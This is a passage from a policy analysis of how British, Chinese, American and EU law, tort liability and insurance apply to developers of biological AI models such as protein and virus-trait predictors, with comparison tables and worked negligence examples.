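The UK has no general AI statute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this to a deliberate choice. By 2022 the government had decided that existing regulators should oversee the use of AI with a light touch, and that its development should not be regulated. A hospital regulator can therefore act on a diagnostic tool, but no regulator is responsible for reviewing a protein model before its developer publishes it.

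ChatGPT made British ministers less comfortable with this approach. In 2023 the government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to study the risks of advanced models. The government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues found that it had not delivered them by July 2025, and no such law appears to have followed. Even if passed, it might not have covered biological models, since "the most powerful" would probably have meant leading general-purpose models.

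CLTR has argued that specialist biological tools will probably need different measures from frontier models. Ritchie and colleagues also separate the two, proposing a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI and defensive measures against the risks from biological design tools. Their proposal leaves the developers of those tools without a duty. But the division makes sense if one expects the tools to remain cheap and widely available, because a regulator that supervises five or ten companies would struggle to supervise hundreds of laboratories.

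Of the four British instruments that Manlangit and colleagues examined, the Biological Security Strategy addresses AI the most. According to its 2025 implementation report, AI-enabled scientific tools create both opportunities and risks of misuse. However, the strategy is not legally binding. The code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI is voluntary and covers the protection of AI systems, not what a biological model might produce.

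The UK government published guidance on synthesis screening in October 2024, asking suppliers to check their orders and customers, and users to buy from suppliers that do. Hopkins counts the UK among the places with initiatives parallel to the American one, but the government does not appear to have made the guidance binding. British law requires a risk assessment before anyone genetically modifies an organism in a laboratory, but that duty falls on whoever does the laboratory work, who may have no connection to the model's developer.

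Research funding is a less forceful way to impose biosecurity duties in Britain than in the United States. Major funders of British biology, including the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, have long asked applicants to consider whether others could misuse their research. They could ask the same about a model's weights and training data. An applicant's own account of the risk would be weaker evidence than an evaluation of the model, but funders would have it before the model was built.

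The most recent British measure is an investment in a new independent non-profit, announced on 24 October 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in the form of computing power, model credits, technical support and trusted access to their models. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

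This could reduce the harm from an attack or accident whatever tool people used. It also gives the UK a group of specialists with access to advanced biological models, whose expertise would be useful to a future regulator. Basecamp Research will provide its own models, and Google DeepMind will look to provide some of its specialised ones. But the lab has no power to make developers hand over a model, and testing other people's models isn't among its initial tasks. If it took on that work, it would have a conflict of interest at least when it examined the products of these two companies, because it relies on them for up to two thirds of its resources.

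### China

China has more binding law in this area than Britain. Its central statute, the Biosecurity Law, took effect in April 2021 and sorts biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk according to the harm it could do to public health, agriculture or the environment. Those doing the work must judge which category it belongs to and watch for changes. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work. They must get approval for the project or register it, assess its risks and prepare plans to control them.

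If training a biological AI model counts as biotechnology research, this is close to the missing duty. It would apply before the work began, regardless of the amount of compute, and to private companies as well as universities. The law defines the activity as using scientific and engineering principles to understand, alter, synthesise or use living things. "Understand" is a broad term. A model that predicts how a virus will evade immunity (case C) helps people understand the virus, which is close enough to a living thing for the purposes of a biosecurity law.

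The opposite reading is also reasonable, because the categories work most naturally for laboratory projects, where an official can see which organism is involved and what the researchers plan to do to it. A broad protein model is hard to place because most of its uses are harmless but a few might not be. How it is classified depends largely on the standards and lists that government departments draw up, and on whether these mention computational work.

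In China, an organisation that ignores the official safety rules for biotechnology research faces a warning and a fine of up to 200,000 yuan. If the organisation refuses to comply or causes serious consequences, the maximum fine rises to 2 million yuan and the authorities can also stop the research. Penalties for research that the state has banned are much heavier and can include long professional bans.

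China's 2023 measures on ethics review may be a better fit for AI models. They cover research that involves no people or laboratory animals but could raise ethical risks for life and health, the environment or public order. Organisations working on sensitive topics in the life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics committee, which weighs a project's risks before it starts. A second group of experts must review certain listed projects, such as those that create new species that could greatly affect human health. A committee could reasonably ask the developer of a virus model what other people might do with the model. But the measures also leave it considerable room to decide that software is harmless until someone uses it in a laboratory, as some protein designers argue.

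China's 2023 rules on generative AI are a poor match for a protein model offered to drug companies. They apply to services that offer text, images, audio, video and similar content to the Chinese public, and they exclude organisations that only do research or use a model internally. They require security assessments only for services that could influence public opinion.

China's lawmakers amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from January 2026, adding its first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for later rules, but by itself it creates no duty for developers, and it doesn't mention biology.

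The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists the misuse of knowledge about biological weapons as a risk of AI. It proposes to grade risk by where people use an application, how capable it is and how widely it is used. An application that designed pathogens should rank near the top on the first two factors, even if only a few specialists used it. A grading system that gave too much weight to how widely an application is used could underrate it, much as the size and popularity criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act would underrate a small model. The framework is voluntary, so a high grade would not yet oblige a developer to do anything.

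### Who is bound, and by what

The last column shows whether a measure obliges the developer of a biological AI model to assess the model's risk.

| Measure | Who is bound | Main duty | Sanction | Duty to assess a biological model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Developers of foundation models above 10²⁶ operations, chiefly those with revenues above $500 million | Publish and follow a risk framework; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Only above a threshold far beyond ESM3 and Evo 2 |
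| **New York, RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | The same group, if the model has a link to New York; academic research at the state's universities is exempt | Much the same, with faster reporting | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | As in California |
| **US, Executive Order 14292** | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Stay out of dangerous gain-of-function research | Loss of funding; up to five years' ineligibility; False Claims Act | No |
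| **US, NSTM-6** (fully from October 2027) | The same recipients, and suppliers that want their custom | Buy DNA and synthesis machines only from certified suppliers | As above for recipients; suppliers need certification to sell to them | No |
| **White House Accord** | Six AI companies, by their own promise | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | None in law | Perhaps, for a signatory's own frontier models |
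| **UK, screening guidance** | Nobody | Suppliers and users are asked to support screening | None | No |
| **China, Biosecurity Law** | Organisations doing biotechnology research and development | Judge the risk category; get approval or register riskier work | Fines of up to 2 million yuan for breaking safety rules; heavier penalties for banned research | Possibly, if training a model counts as biotechnology research |
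| **China, ethics review measures** | Organisations doing sensitive research in the life sciences, medicine or AI | Put projects before an ethics committee | Penalties under other laws; institutional discipline | Possibly, at the committee's discretion |

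## Liability and insurance

A developer with no duty to test its model may still have to pay compensation if the model helps someone cause harm. If the likely compensation is large enough, the developer has a reason to test anyway, and its insurer may require it. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* (October 2026) argues that liability and insurance shape people's behaviour well before anything goes wrong. For biological AI models this incentive is probably weak, because victims would struggle to prove a claim and few developers could pay the damages from a catastrophe.

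### A negligence claim, step by step

American courts would mostly apply ordinary state tort law, which decides when someone must pay for harming another person. The only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today is negligence, according to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A claimant has to prove four things:

1. **Duty:** the developer had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
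2. **Breach:** it didn't take that care.
3. **Causation:** its carelessness led to the harm, and closely enough for the law to hold it responsible.
4. **Damage:** the claimant suffered an injury or loss that the law recognises.

Suppose a university group publishes the weights of a model like the one in case C, which predicts one trait of one virus family. A criminal uses the model alongside a chatbot, published papers and a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders. People die, and their families sue the university.

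The families have a reasonable argument on duty. People generally owe a duty of care to anyone they foreseeably put at risk, but courts have limited this duty for sellers whose customers might misuse what they buy. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check that buyers have a driving licence. Ramakrishnan points out that misuse is easier to foresee for a narrow model than for a general one, because a narrow model has far fewer uses. So the narrowness that keeps this model out of the AI Act's general-purpose rules would help the families in court.

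Breach is harder to prove. One common test, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes as debated, compares the cost of a precaution (B) with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Failing to take the precaution is careless if

B < ΔP × L,

where ΔP is how much the precaution lowers the chance of harm and L is the size of the loss. With invented numbers, a $200,000 evaluation is worth doing against a $10 billion outbreak if it lowers the chance of one by more than 1 in 50,000. Nobody can estimate ΔP that precisely for a biological model. The university could also say that it did what everyone else does, since only 3% of the tools in one survey had any safeguards. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, and the families could reply that Biohub managed to evaluate its models before release.

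### The weakest points in the claim

The university would probably argue that the criminal's own decision broke the chain of causation. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. Under its rule, which *Operational Agency* (2026) cites, a later act doesn't break the chain if it falls within the risk the defendant created. If the university's mistake was to ignore the danger of misuse, this argument would therefore be a weak defence. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow the defence only when a user defeats a model's safeguards by sophisticated means, which would rule it out for a model with no safeguards. But courts differ on how foreseeable a crime must be, so the university might still win on this point in some states.

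The families must also show that the model mattered. Civil courts generally require them to prove that the attack would more likely than not have failed without it. If the model multiplied the criminal's chance of success by R, and never turned a success into a failure, the probability that it made the difference is

1 − 1/R.

This probability exceeds 50% only if R is greater than 2. In the earlier invented examples of the chain of steps, a tool that eased four steps multiplied the chance of success by 5.1, which gives 80%. A tool that made six easy steps certain multiplied it by 1.9, which gives 47%, so the claim would fail even though the tool nearly doubled the risk.

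No published trial has measured R for skilled users of a biological model. R also depends on what else the criminal could have used. If an older free model would have worked just as well, R is 1 and the university owes nothing. The older model's developer owes nothing either, because nobody used that model. Open weights leave no record of use on the developer's servers, so the families would need evidence from the criminal's own computer. Someone would first have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to build a national capability for identifying deliberate outbreaks, including tools that can recognise agents designed with AI.

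Finally, the university may not have the money. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, finds that losses from large AI disasters could exceed what any victim or downstream company can absorb or insure. The same is true of most developers of biological models. A start-up with $20 million in assets loses the same amount whether the harm comes to $20 million or $10 billion. Its assets would cover only 0.2% of the larger loss, and liability gives it no financial reason to prevent the rest.

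Courts could partly correct for this with punitive damages, which go beyond the claimant's own loss. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that these awards should account for risks too large to insure. A developer whose carelessness caused a small accident would then pay extra because the same carelessness could have caused a disaster. However, courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual loss.

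### The Belfer Center's two models of liability

An appendix to the report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues is unusual in applying liability rules directly to biological design tools. It recommends that legislators give developers of these tools a specific duty of care, on the grounds that developers can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That is plausible before a tool is released, but afterwards a DNA supplier may be able to stop a dangerous order for much less.

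The first of the appendix's two approaches follows SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, test their models and keep the results. According to the appendix, a developer that skipped these steps would have been presumed careless unless it proved otherwise, while one that had followed a good plan in good faith would have had a defence. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but legislators could apply its standard of care to smaller ones.

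The second approach is strict liability, which means that the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. It is based on the rule for wild animals, under which someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, however strong the cage. Supporters say that AI models are similarly unpredictable and that safeguards reduce the danger without removing it.

Ramakrishnan is doubtful about strict liability for AI. Courts have generally applied it to people who use very dangerous things, not to those who sell them. It also makes a developer pay for all of a model's harms, although the developer earns only part of its benefits. That could discourage useful releases, much as liability seems to have pushed some vaccines off the market. The objection is weaker for the ability to design new pathogens, which Ramakrishnan accepts as a plausible example of an abnormally dangerous capability. But even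 strict liability would not solve the problems of causation and money. The Future of Life Institute limits its strict liability bill to general-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover ESM3 or Evo 2.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU already makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, under the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853. The directive treats software as a product, whether installed or used through the cloud, and AI providers as manufacturers. It excludes information and "the mere source code of software" (text on Lexaris), so a developer might argue that bare model weights are only information.

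The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament. ESM3 and Biohub's May 2026 models came out earlier, so they fall under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, its reasonably foreseeable use and the other products that people are likely to use with it. A developer would argue that a protein model that accurately carries out a malicious request is no more defective than a kitchen knife used in a stabbing. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the directive's examples are inattentive machine operators and children, whose behaviour is very different from a terrorist's. A claimant would have a better case if the developer had advertised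 a safety filter that failed.

Other parts of the directive help claimants more. A manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party, such as a criminal, also contributed to the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely, although the manufacturer can rebut this. A court must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. No such requirement exists for most biological AI models, so people harmed by those models can't use this presumption. A legal duty to evaluate models could therefore also make compensation claims easier.

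Developers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Since reliable tests for biological models barely exist, some developers might succeed with this defence. Only individuals can claim compensation, mainly for death, injury and damage to private property. A business that had to close during an outbreak couldn't claim its lost income.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Lawmakers didn't want to hamper research or innovation, according to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. Payment isn't the only sign of commerce, since IAPP (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts. For models released under the new rules, the five cases would look roughly like this:

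| | Who might be liable | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| **A: large protein model through an API** | The company that offers it | Showing that a design made on request is a defect |
| **B: open-weight sibling** | The same company, if the release is part of its business | Proving who used the model and how |
| **C: narrow predictor, published by a university as open source** | Probably nobody | The open-source exclusion |
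| **D: agent that runs biological models** | The company that sells the agent, including for defects in a free model it built in | Tracing the harm to a defect |
| **E: general-purpose model with extra biological training** | Whoever altered it, if they supply it commercially | Showing that the alteration was substantial |

In case E, the directive's test for alterations suits biology better than the compute test that the Commission uses for altered models under the AI Act. Under the directive, an alteration can be substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk, unless product safety rules set a different test. Even a small amount of training on virus data could therefore count as a substantial alteration.

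The open-source exclusion has the same drawback as the public-domain exemption in export control. A university that published its weights without conditions would be safer from claims than a company that kept its model on a server and screened users. LawAI described a similar problem to the US Senate in 2023. If developers are liable for stolen weights but not for published ones, some may publish their weights to avoid liability.

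### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for claims based on fault, which remain a matter for national law. The directive would have let courts demand evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It gave formal notice of the withdrawal on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

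Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also justified withdrawing the AI Liability Directive by arguing that it would have produced different rules in different member states (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). Parliament's internal market committee had already called the proposal premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). American pressure may have played a part, since the Commission announced the withdrawal just after Vice President Vance criticised European regulation in Paris. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the proposal was already in trouble.

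Victims of biological misuse probably lost little when the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive would have let courts order developers to disclose evidence only about high-risk AI systems, and biological models rarely fall into that category. It would also have let courts presume that a developer's fault caused the AI's output, but victims would still have had to prove that the output contributed to their harm.

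### What insurers could add

One company may supply the AI model, another the DNA, and a third may run the experiment, so it is unclear who could best have prevented an accident. An infection can also cross borders and keep spreading after the laboratory has stopped work. Nobody knows in advance which country's courts would hear a case or which insurance policy would pay. NTI wants insurers, lawyers and biosecurity specialists to work on these problems together before an accident happens.

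NTI says that the AI developer knows what its model can do, but this overstates what most developers of biological models know, since few have published any evaluation. The lawsuits it cites involve chatbots. The closest to biological misuse is a British Columbia case alleging that OpenAI failed to warn the police about threats before the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. A ruling in that case could show how far an AI company must guard against a user's violence. It would be less relevant to the developer of an open model, who can't see what users do.

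Insurers can require precautions as a condition of cover, so they could in principle act as private inspectors. NTI proposed insurance standards for the life sciences in 2018. But experience with cyber insurance is discouraging. At an event reported by techUK (2026), Lukasz Szpruch said insurers had relied on superficial surveys and that many customers chose whichever insurer asked the fewest questions. Fear of lawsuits also made companies less willing to share information about breaches.

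*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes how insurers are now pulling back from AI in general. One alternative is a mutual insurer, which its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one for frontier AI companies. The companies would enforce standards and review one another's incidents because their own money would be at stake. This might work for a few rich companies, but it seems unlikely to work for hundreds of university laboratories.

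### Why courts can't replace a regulator

The threat of a lawsuit can change what developers do before a catastrophe, so the usual objection to relying on liability, that courts act only afterwards, is slightly unfair. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) even treats the timing as an advantage, since tort law penalises only risks that turn out to be real. That argument makes sense for frequent, modest accidents, from which developers and courts can learn, but much less sense for pandemics, where the aim is to prevent even the first.

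Courts are also poorly suited to setting standards. A judge decides whether one developer was careless on one occasion, often years later, and can't quickly publish a test for all developers to use. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that liability "should not be the primary mechanism" for preventing harm from biological design tools. They would rely mainly on safety requirements before release and controlled access afterwards.

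Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make developers less safe by discouraging them from investigating dangers, since an investigation creates documents that a claimant can later use against them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues instead that thorough records reduce a responsible developer's exposure. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether courts expect developers to evaluate their models. As long as hardly anyone evaluates biological models, a developer that doesn't is unlikely to seem careless unless the law requires evaluation.

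### Safe harbours and compulsory insurance

A safe harbour protects developers from some claims if they follow a set standard. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* proposes one for developers that submit their models to independent biological testing and address the risks it reveals. The main recommendations from Sherwood-Randall and colleagues combine binding requirements with safe harbours for organisations that use independent audits, adversarial testing and sequence screening.

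*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors fully protecting developers from tort claims about user misuse, but also considers a presumption in their favor that claimants can rebut. The presumption seems much safer for biology. Current tests are poor, so full protection could leave victims without compensation because a developer had passed a weak test. With a presumption, victims could still win by showing that the developer had ignored a specific warning.

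A safe harbour also helps a developer only if it blocks claims that might otherwise succeed. A company selling access to a powerful model might value that protection highly, but the university in the example already has several good defences and would gain little from an expensive evaluation to qualify for it. Developers like the university would therefore tend not to join a voluntary scheme.

Compulsory insurance would provide some money to pay claims, but insurers need to know roughly how likely a claim is to set a price. For $10 million of cover, the expected annual cost is $1,000 if the annual chance of a full claim is 1 in 10,000, and $100,000 if it is 1 in 100. An insurer that can't tell which models are riskier will refuse cover or charge all developers a similar price, so careful developers would save little. Losses above $10 million would need another source of money, such as the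 no-fault compensation schemes that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) considers for harm from AI agents.

Compulsory insurance would best suit a hosted model like the large ESM3, because the host would have to renew its policy every year and could lose cover if it stopped checking users. An insurer has little influence over an open model after release. It could demand an evaluation beforehand, but a regulator could demand the same evaluation without waiting for a market in biological AI insurance to develop.
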